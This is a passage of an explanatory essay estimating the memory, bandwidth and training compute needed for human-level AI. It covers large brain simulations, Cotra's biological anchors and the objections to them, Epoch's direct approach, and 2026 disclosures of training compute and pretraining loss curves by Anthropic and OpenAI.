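He also conceded that he had blurred the difference between how much a system has stored and how much it could store. A huge network trained on a single word, for example, has stored almost nothing but could store an enormous amount. Spare capacity seems to help with learning, perhaps because it lets a system keep track of many possible explanations, most of which turn out to be false. A system that keeps learning while it runs, as he thinks a human-level one must, could therefore need much more memory than its knowledge takes up.

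Human-level AI presumably also needs some minimum amount of memory. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence could probably fit human-equivalent intelligence onto an Intel 286, a chip from 1982. Byrnes replied that the 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which he suspects is too little to hold the knowledge needed for a world as complicated as this one.

### The objection that brains are sparse

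Another commenter accepted 10^14 signals per second but denied that an RTX 4090 could process them. Graphics processors reach their rated speed only on dense matrices, in which nearly every entry is nonzero. Each neuron connects to a tiny fraction of the others, so a matrix of the brain's connections consists mostly of zeros, and the card would spend most of its time multiplying by zero. The commenter estimated that even a local patch of cortex has at most a tenth of the possible connections. Representing the brain's 10^14 synapses as dense matrices would therefore require 10^15 entries. Processing them 100 times a second would take 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times the figure Byrnes used.

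A program can skip the zeros by storing only the real connections, but then it has to read about one byte for every operation. That comes to 10^14 bytes per second, or the combined bandwidth of 100 cards.

The commenter also did not think that compression would solve the problem, because compact storage tends to make retrieval slower. A neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very little space, but the computer has to use every parameter to work out a single point. A search tree takes up far more space but finds the same point in a few steps. If the brain uses large, fast storage like the search tree, compressing its knowledge into 10 gigabytes would increase the computation needed to use it.

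Byrnes answered that, if this were so, the brain should get much more thinking out of each operation than a compact language model does. He compared a forward and backward pass through GPT-3, which he put at 3 × 10^11 FLOP, with a tenth of the cortex working for 0.3 seconds, which takes 3 × 10^12. By this measure GPT-3 uses a tenth as much computation. His figure for GPT-3 is too low, since at six FLOP per parameter the two passes take about 10^12, or about a third as much as the cortex. The commenter worked through similar numbers and found the two roughly equal. Neither result suggests that the brain saves a lot of computation by using so many synapses. But the comparison equates one pass through GPT-3 with one human thought, which is little more than a guess. The commenter also offered another explanation, that the extra synapses might let the brain learn language from perhaps a hundredth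 of the data a language model needs.

Byrnes also argued that a program does not need one simulated neuron for each real one. If the brain represents an item by a random set of active neurons, a program can give the item a serial number instead. A single function might replace a group of 100 closely connected neurons.

The commenter's case is strong for a network wired like the brain. The single-card estimate depends on a more compact design that works as well, and nobody has built one. Byrnes lists, among the most likely ways he could be badly wrong, that one should count synapses after all and that the system needs 10 to 100 terabytes.

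### Reading 100 trillion synapses

If the system does need a one-byte value for every synapse, it needs 10^14 bytes in total. An RTX 4090 reads 10^12 bytes per second, so even if it could hold them all, reading them once would take 100 seconds. If thinking at human speed took ten passes through the data every second, the card would be a thousand times too slow.

| Arrangement | Bytes to read | Time for one pass |
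|---|---|---|
| One byte per synapse, one card | 10^14 | 100 seconds |
| Half a byte per synapse, one card | 5 × 10^13 | 50 seconds |
| Compressed to 100 gigabytes, one card | 10^11 | 0.1 seconds |
| Compressed to 10 gigabytes, one card | 10^10 | 0.01 seconds |
| One byte per synapse, spread over 4,200 cards | 10^14 | 0.024 seconds |

Even if the card read only the synapses that receive a spike, at Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, it would still need 10 to 100 seconds to read the values for one second of brain activity. In practice it would take longer, because memory delivers data in blocks and the required bytes are scattered.

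Batching means using each value for several copies of the system before fetching the next one. With one multiplication and one addition per value, the card could serve about 40 copies in the time it takes to serve one. Each copy would still wait 100 seconds for a pass, so batching increases the hardware's total output but not the speed of any one copy. It also requires all the copies to use the same values. Copies that learned different things would gradually need separate memories.

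Spreading the data over many cards shortens the time needed to read it, because each card reads only its own share. Just holding 10^14 bytes takes about 4,200 cards, which together could read all of it about 40 times a second. Memory capacity then determines how many cards the machine needs, and the remaining difficulty is sending signals between cards.

### What the largest brain simulations run into

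Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory capacity and the bandwidth of links between chips, rather than raw processing power, are now the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains. Their report describes a model of the human cerebellum, the densely packed structure at the back of the brain, and the Digital Twin Brain, a model of the whole human brain. A later simulation covers the whole mouse cortex in much finer detail, with hundreds of compartments per neuron. It needed no more than 32 seconds to simulate each second of brain activity, one of its makers told GeekWire. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of the four simulations. It ran on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer that took first place in the ranking of the world's fastest machines, according to Scientific American's *China’s LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings with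 more than two quintillion calculations*.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 82,944 nodes (separate computers) of the K computer | 578 |
| Digital Twin Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes of Fugaku | up to 32 |
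| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes of LineShine | not given |

CerebroSim sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of the combined peak of the nodes it used, which is about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Feng and colleagues explain that delivering spikes involves irregular reads from memory, with very little arithmetic per read.

The full model needs at least 4,608 nodes, which together have about 2.7 petabytes of memory, or 27 bytes per synapse. This agrees with an earlier measurement. *Scaling of a large-scale simulation…* (2019) found a range of 25 to 32 bytes per synapse, and 837 gigabytes for one square centimetre of cortex.

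The figures in *Scaling of a large-scale simulation of synchronous slow-wave and asynchronous awake-like activity* (2019) include software overhead. A program has to record which neuron each synapse leads to and how long the signal takes, as well as the synapse's strength. At 31 bytes per synapse, the worked example's 10^14 bytes become about 3 × 10^15.

Like Izhikevich, Feng and colleagues can avoid storing the synapses. Their program generates the connections at random, following statistics from brain scans, so it can recreate a neuron's synapses from a short seed number whenever the neuron fires. In a test on part of the model, recreating synapses this way and using a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. The method works because the synapses are random and never change. It could not recreate connections that learning had changed, since the seed contains no record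 of those changes.

The Digital Twin Brain has less than 5 bytes of memory per synapse. It doesn't store information about individual synapses, according to Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*. Even so, *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) reports that memory size largely determined how many neurons each processor could take, and that the slowest processor limited the speed of all the others.

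Spikes make very small messages, which use the links between nodes inefficiently. In CerebroSim the average message is 357 bytes, while network links work best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Sent one by one, such messages would use only about 4% of a link's bandwidth. Feng and colleagues therefore bundle messages that are going the same way. Because signals take time to travel through a real brain, the program can also send many spikes before the receiving neurons need them. Together these changes made the simulation 59% to 262% faster than it was with standard communication methods.

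Smaller models have the same problem. Golosio and colleagues identify communication between nodes as the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons. Their model of 32 visual areas in the macaque cortex has only 4.1 million neurons, but on 32 graphics processors it ran about 15 times slower than real time.

### Language models and small devices

Language models suit this hardware much better, because they consist largely of dense matrices and many users can share one set of weights. The leading developers don't publish the sizes of their models, but the larger Apertus, at 140 gigabytes, takes up about half the memory of one Rubin chip. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters would need four chips, plus room for the intermediate results that the system keeps for each user's text. Many large models use only a small share of their weights for each token. If the trillion-parameter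 model used 3%, it would read 30 gigabytes per token instead of 1,000, although all the weights would still have to be in memory.

Storing one byte for each of the brain's synapses would take a hundred times as much memory as that model. Five of NVIDIA's 72-chip Rubin systems could hold those bytes and read them all in about 15 milliseconds. Storing 31 bytes per synapse would take about 150 systems, or nearly 11,000 chips. That is a large installation, but Zanichelli and colleagues describe an AI cluster with 100,000 chips of an older type.

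A single consumer device has much less memory. At half a byte per parameter, the RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes could hold at most 48 billion parameters, which is too few for the larger Apertus model. Speed is less of a problem, because the card could read a 20-gigabyte model 50 times a second and so generate up to 50 tokens a second for one user.

Far smaller models are enough for some tasks. Byrnes estimates that a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play chess at a superhuman level. By comparison, a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. At four bytes each, 50 million parameters take up 200 megabytes. Byrnes also believes that at least decent models for recognising speech, producing speech, analysing images or controlling a robot's movements would each compress to less than a gigabyte.

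These are separate abilities, and original science may need much more. Christiano said in 2018 that science clearly makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but that nobody knew how much better. He thought it conceivable that a system only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would do both much better than people.

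## The compute needed for training

The rule from the Apertus example can be written as C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, which took about 6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The rule holds for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, N is the number used per token.

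The rule gives the compute needed to train a model of known size. Forecasters in 2020 didn't know how many parameters or tokens a human-level system would need, so some based these numbers on biology and others extrapolated from the measured performance of smaller models.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of training data. The usual measure of performance is the loss, which is lower the more probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published this law for language models:

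Loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is an estimate of how unpredictable text is even to a perfect model. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the data grows. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the equation gives a loss of 1.94. Training on ten times as many tokens would take ten times the compute and lower the loss only to 1.86. Even with the best division of compute between parameters and data, making the removable part of the loss (everything above 1.69) ten times smaller takes about three million times as much compute.

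A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but nobody can tell from a loss of 1.86 whether the model could do a scientist's job. To forecast the compute needed for human-level AI, researchers must also assume how large the model has to be or how low its loss has to get.

### The biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra used figures from biology to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) model with the methods of 2020. "Transformative" here means that the model, run in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra made six estimates, each based on a different biological anchor or a different assumption about training, and gave each a probability.

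*The lifetime anchor* treats growing up as the training run. Cotra supposed that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from birth to peak productivity. At 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, the calculation is:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

This estimate is only about three times the figure for GPT-3, and Cotra thought it far too low. Machines learn from much more experience than people do. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with some grasp of faces, objects and language that a model has to learn. She therefore multiplied the estimate by a thousand, to 10^27.

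She then raised the median to 10^28 because of what companies could already afford. AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million to train. Many companies could have paid for a run a thousand times larger, and she reasoned that one of them would have done so if that were enough for transformative AI.

*The evolution anchor* includes the computation that went into producing the brain. The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which Cotra rounded to 10^16 seconds. For most of that time, she assumed, the typical animal was about as complex as a nematode worm, whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 FLOP/s, and about 10^21 such animals were alive at once. Together they performed 10^25 FLOP/s:

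10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

The estimate based on the whole history of animal life is 10^17 times the raw lifetime figure. Whether training is compared to that history or to one childhood therefore matters far more than any plausible error in the estimate of the brain's speed.

Engineers can probably produce intelligence with less computation than evolution used. AlphaStar's training took less computation than the world's animals performed in one second, and judged by that amount alone, it should have been no more capable than the first tiny jellyfish-like creatures. Evolution also used much larger populations than the search needed, and an animal's survival is a noisy test of its intelligence. Cotra accepted these points but left the figure at 10^41, partly to allow for things she had omitted, such as the evolution of whatever came before neurons. She also counted only the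 animals' nervous systems, and simulating a world for 10^21 worms might well take more computation than simulating the worms. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* suggests 1.79 × 10^40 instead, a small change on this scale.

*The three neural network anchors* use the brain only to set the size of the model. Cotra assumed that it would need about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her figure for the brain. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, such as three or four words of text. From the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, she estimated that such a model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, roughly as many as the brain has synapses. She then used this formula:

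Training compute = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of data points

She used earlier scaling results to estimate the number of data points at 1,700 × N^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10^14 for this model. The horizon length is the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be months for managing a long project, because the results of a decision take that long to appear.

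With a horizon of 8.8 hours (3.2 × 10^4 seconds), the calculation is 10^16 × 3.2 × 10^4 × 6.5 × 10^14, or about 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Cotra used a range of values for each input, and her published median is lower, at 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

She said she was most uncertain about the horizon length. A model could probably learn to answer customer service calls with a short horizon, since a listener can usually judge each reply immediately. But she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution produced that ability by selecting among animals whose generations lasted months or years, so training might need horizons of similar length.

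To test this reasoning, Cotra estimated the cost of training a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. With a horizon of one hour, 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10^9 parameters, the formula gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at the prices she assumed. (Her printed calculation has 10^11 where the number of parameters should be, but only the smaller number gives her result.) The estimate is consistent with the fact that nobody had trained such a model by 2020.

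Developers might also find ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward behaviour that they expect to be useful later, as adults do when they praise a child for doing homework. A long piece of reasoning can consist of short steps that a model learns separately. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 trained with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty. It still learned to beat people because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

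If a model needs some training at every horizon from a second to 32 years, the compute required depends on how the data is divided among the horizons. Cotra tried a rule in which a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains goes to the next, and so on. The average horizon is 4.4 years with a share of 20% and 15 minutes with a share of 80%. Training compute is proportional to the average horizon, so raising the share from 20% to 80% reduces it by a factor of about 150,000.

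*The genome anchor* uses the same formula with far fewer parameters. The human genome contains about 750 million bytes, and evolution searched among genomes, not complete brains. Cotra therefore set the parameter count at 7.5 × 10^8 and the horizon at about five years, and kept the computation at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. The median estimate for training is 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

She doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact, since each parameter would have to take part in more than ten million operations every subjective second. There was also some evidence against the anchor. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's. If genome size determined how much data a model needs, training a model to learn new video games quickly should have cost less than $3 million in 2020, but attempts to do so had failed.

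| Anchor | Main inputs | Median training compute, 2020 methods (FLOP) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, then adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 3 × 10^14 parameters, 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, 5 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^14 parameters, 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
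| Neural network, long horizon | 3 × 10^14 parameters, 1 year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^25 FLOP/s for 10^16 seconds | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. The probabilities are Cotra's own judgments.

To turn these requirements into dates, she predicted when a developer could afford them. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, she assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on one training run could rise to 1% of the largest country's GDP. The model's probability of transformative AI was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and she rounded the median to 2050.

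### An objection to the whole method

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that this kind of forecast would fail whichever biological quantity it used. Brains and chips use energy so differently that nobody would predict human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. He thought they would use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know so little about how either a brain or a future AI uses it.

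The amount of computation a system needs also depends on how much its designers know, and we can't predict from biology how fast that knowledge will grow. Yudkowsky expected estimates based on biology to err on the high side. In about 2006, someone calculated that evolution had used around 10^43 operations and concluded that AI was a long way off. Yudkowsky dismissed the number as far too high, although he did not foresee that gradient descent would become the standard training method. He reasoned that people would need to repeat evolution only if they had no idea how to design a mind, and that they were likely to learn a method that took less computation.

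Cotra assumed that algorithms improve at a steady rate, which Yudkowsky doubted. At her rate, methods would have become about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021. Researchers using the methods of 2006 could then have matched anything AI did in 2021 with 50 times the computing power, which he found implausible.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky (2021), then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, argued that the anchors were useful as a limit. He reasoned that if a brute-force method would work, someone could build transformative AI once that method became affordable, and sooner if anyone found a cheaper one. New methods would then make the forecast too late but not useless. He conceded that the anchors gave people who already expected AI sooner on other grounds no reason to change their minds.

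This defence requires the brute-force method to work. Yudkowsky suspected that it would not, and that a model with GPT-3's design would not get far beyond GPT-3's level, even at the size of a brain. Karnofsky thought something close to that design was a strong contender. He was closer to the truth on this point, because developers have since gone far beyond GPT-3 with models descended from it, although they also added new kinds of training.

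However, Cotra treated her median as a central estimate because she thought that other errors in the model roughly offset its bias towards late dates. An upper limit can't serve as a central estimate without evidence of how far below it the true value lies. The anchors don't provide that evidence, so the objection to using them to pick a year still holds.

### How the forecast has aged

In 2022, Cotra moved her own median forecast to 2040. She had come to think that automating AI research might be enough to transform the world, and that training with short horizons might be enough to automate that research.

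*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Scott Alexander, 2026) compares Cotra's forecast with Epoch AI's data on the years after 2020 and attributes most of the error to one input. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computation. But she assumed that better algorithms would make each FLOP about 1.3 times as effective every year, and in Epoch AI's data the factor was 3. Effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold. Over five years, this compounds to about 140,000-fold instead of 600-fold.

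She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years, or by half every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no system yet performs. Alexander says that later research found faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet. She had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

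In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up its own development. Its median forecast was 2043, which moved to 2030 when John Crox put in Epoch's figures in 2025. The new figures correct the forecast of when developers would reach a given amount of effective compute, but they don't show whether any of the anchors was the right amount. According to Alexander, the choice of anchor has little effect on the date, because the medium-horizon anchor alone gives nearly the same result as all six together.

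Alexander also considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out, since by early 2026 AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being human-level in general. That doesn't follow, because the length of the tasks a model can do is different from the horizon used to train it. Developers first train language models to predict the next token, which has one of the shortest horizons possible, and the resulting models can do tasks that take people hours. This counts in favour of the anchor, but it doesn't prove that short horizons are enough, since developers also train the models on longer tasks.

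### Epoch's direct approach

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed the direct approach, a way to estimate training compute without using biology. If a model writes scientific papers so well that an expert who reads a whole paper can't tell whether a person wrote it, then for practical purposes the model can do the thinking that goes into writing such a paper. The direct approach uses a scaling law to estimate how much compute it would take to train such a model.

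The calculation works because the removable part of the loss measures how easily a reader can distinguish the model's text from human text. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example above has a removable loss of about 0.25. An ideal judge reading human text would therefore gain, on average, 0.25 units of evidence per token that the model did not write it. Odds of ten to one require 2.3 units (the natural logarithm of 10), so the judge would need about nine tokens to reach them.

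For a paper of 10,000 tokens to pass the same test, the removable loss would have to fall to about 0.00023. By Hoffmann's equation, that takes about 10^43 FLOP, more than the evolution anchor. But human readers are much worse than an ideal judge. If they need ten times as much text to reach the same confidence, the removable loss can be ten times higher, and the compute needed falls to about 10^37 FLOP. These figures only illustrate the method and are not Barnett and Besiroglu's own estimates.

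Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as an upper bound, because imitating human text perfectly may be an inefficient way to learn science. Even as a bound, it depends on an extrapolation as doubtful as the comparison with biology that the direct approach replaces. The example extends the equation at least thirteen orders of magnitude beyond the training runs used to fit it. It also requires the estimate of 1.69 for the unpredictability of text to be accurate to about four decimal places, since an error of 0.01 would be more than forty times the removable loss.

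### Training compared with running

Byrnes pointed out in 2023 that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about seven orders of magnitude lower when estimated from brains than from machine learning. This ratio is how long the finished system could run on the compute used to train it. For a person, using the lifetime anchor, it is 10^24 FLOP divided by 10^15 FLOP/s, or 32 years. For Cotra's short-horizon model, it is 10^31 FLOP divided by 10^16 FLOP/s, or about 32 million years, and for her medium-horizon model it is about 100 billion years.

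An existing dense model takes three times as much computation per token to train as to run. The time it could run on its training compute is therefore three times the number of training tokens divided by the tokens it generates per second. The larger Apertus model, trained on 15 trillion tokens and generating ten tokens a second, could run for about 143,000 years. That is about 4,500 times the figure for a person, a much smaller gap than Byrnes's.

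The ratio also affects how many copies of a system its developer could run. Suppose training takes one year, and the developer then uses the same hardware to run copies at human speed. The hardware would have enough computing power for 32 copies with the ratio from the lifetime anchor, and for 32 million with the ratio from the short-horizon anchor, though it would also need enough memory for them.

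The low ratio leaves out everything evolution contributed before birth. It applies only to a system that starts with learning methods as good as a baby's, and it excludes the computation researchers would use to find those methods.

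## What advanced AI systems have used

Cotra's median estimates for training range from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Like most figures for leading models, this is an outsider's estimate, because few developers publish records as complete as those for Apertus.

### How outsiders estimate training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two ways for outsiders to estimate how much computation a model's training used. The first counts operations, using the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. The second multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they reached.

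Epoch AI applies the hardware method to iGPT-L, an image model that OpenAI trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days (the work of 2,500 V100 chips in one day, or of 250 chips in ten). With a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30%, the calculation is:

2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

At a utilisation of 50%, the total would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI also had to guess how many bytes OpenAI used for each number, and assumed two. The V100 is only about an eighth as fast with four-byte numbers, so if OpenAI used those, the run took about 10^21 FLOP. The estimate varies more than tenfold, even though OpenAI published both the type of chip and the training time.

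Outsiders usually know less than this. When Epoch AI analysed the growth of training compute, it had utilisation figures for only 22 models. If a developer publishes neither the hardware nor the model's size, outsiders may have to estimate the parameter count from the price of the model's output. Because developers tend to train larger models on more tokens, an error in the parameter count also changes the estimated number of tokens. If tokens rise in proportion to parameters, doubling the parameter estimate quadruples the compute estimate.

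### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

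Developers first train a model like Claude to predict the next token in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as writing code and the training makes successful behaviour more likely. According to a LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, clarified that the 10^26 figure covers these later stages as well as pretraining.

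Anthropic did not publish a total for any model or list the models that stayed below 10^26. "Most" also means that some models may have used more than that. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the sizes of AI models and replied in the same thread, thinks that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, may have exceeded 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 too.

Nesov also explained how one of his own estimates had gone wrong. He had put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, he revised both the size of the model and the amount of data:

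| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 7.8 × 10^13 | 2.7 × 10^13 |
| Training compute by the rule of six | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

He had inferred the model's size partly from Anthropic's profit margins, assuming that its hardware runs at 60–70% of capacity when serving users. If the true share is nearer 40%, the same margins imply a smaller model. None of his changes is large, but together they reduce the total by a factor of four. He chose the new figures to match the disclosure, so they are no better confirmed than the old ones.

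The disclosure also casts doubt on counts of very large models. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the trend suggested there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. If outsiders have overestimated other developers' training compute as they did Anthropic's, fewer models have passed 10^26 FLOP than these counts suggest, which matters for laws that use that figure as a threshold.

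### How fast algorithms improve

Kaplan attributes the low totals to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Researchers can measure such progress by tracking how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. The study of AlexNet used this method, and its result works out to an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year.

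Researchers can also compare many models of different sizes and dates. Suppose that ten times as much compute raises a model's score by 10 points, and that a model trained a year later with the same compute scores 7.8 points higher. The year's improvement in methods then raised the score as much as multiplying the compute by 10^0.78, or about six, would have.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) also estimates a rate of about sixfold a year. It combines the results of many tests into a single scale of capability, so that models can be compared even if they were never given the same test. This rate is twice the threefold rate in the Epoch AI data that Alexander used, and over six years the difference compounds to a factor of 64.

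The estimates differ partly because they measure progress in different ways. The threefold estimate is based on how well language models predict text, so it leaves out any gains from reinforcement learning, which a scale built from test results includes. The rate of progress also seems to depend on the task, since it has been slower in image recognition.

Estimates also differ in whether they track the best models or later models that match them. Once a strong model exists, other developers can train smaller models on its output and reach the same score with much less compute. Estimates of this kind of progress go as high as 60-fold a year, but they are of little use for predicting how much compute it takes to reach a new level of performance.

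All estimates that compare models depend on figures for training compute, which for recent models are often guesses. If outsiders overestimate the compute of the newest models but not of older ones, they will underestimate how fast algorithms improve. For example, with a fourfold overestimate at the end of a two-year period, a true improvement of sixfold a year would look like threefold. Overestimating by the same factor throughout the period would not affect the rate. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the published rates may be too low, but it covers only models released in 2026, so it can't show by how much.

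### Falling loss

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published how the pretraining loss of their models has changed, but not the compute used to reach each loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), was published first, on 22 November. It proposed that developers use log-perplexity, another name for the loss in the scaling laws, as a shared measure of progress.

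The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. All these losses are below the 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated for a perfect model, but that estimate was for general text, and code is easier to predict.

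*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data, leaving out the newest point, an unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. METR, the AI evaluation organisation where Ajeya Cotra works, now puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

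Part of the change could come from the measurement. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. The sample of code is also small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports both concerns but doubts that they explain the shape of the curve. A tokenizer change around 2024 would also not easily explain a break in 2026.

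A simpler explanation is that OpenAI was late to scale up. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements, and then trained with more computing power, which it already had. That would produce a steep fall even if research had never sped up. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra also leave time for another large training run, which outsiders think takes three or four months.

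The data fit this account well. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from a dip for the larger GPT-4.5. If the later fall includes delayed gains, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the underlying pace. The loss fell from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026, or roughly 0.06 a year, which is between METR's two slopes.

Anthropic's curve is a partial test, because its loss kept falling before 2026. If OpenAI's delay were the whole explanation, Anthropic's curve should show no break. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November, and the loss drops sharply at the last one. Delayed scaling therefore probably explains much of OpenAI's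 jump, but perhaps not all of it.

Neither curve shows how quickly algorithms became more efficient, because a developer can lower the loss with better methods, more compute or both. Separating the two effects would require compute figures for each model. The two companies also test on different data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. A given loss doesn't correspond to any known ability either. Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

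### What reinforcement learning adds

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures from Kaplan's post showing that two models with the same loss can differ in capability, so loss does not capture everything about a model. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests in the way Ho and colleagues proposed.

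| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have losses between 0.902 and 0.904, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. That is about twice OpenAI's gain on Epoch AI's public version of the index between April 2025, when o3 scored 147, and March 2026, when GPT-5.4 Pro scored almost 159. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below o1. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

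*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. The exact share is hard to determine because, as Epoch AI points out, developers began to use more reinforcement learning, have models write out their reasoning, and use more compute for each answer, all within a few months. These changes also depend on each other, because extra reasoning helps little unless training has taught the model to use it.

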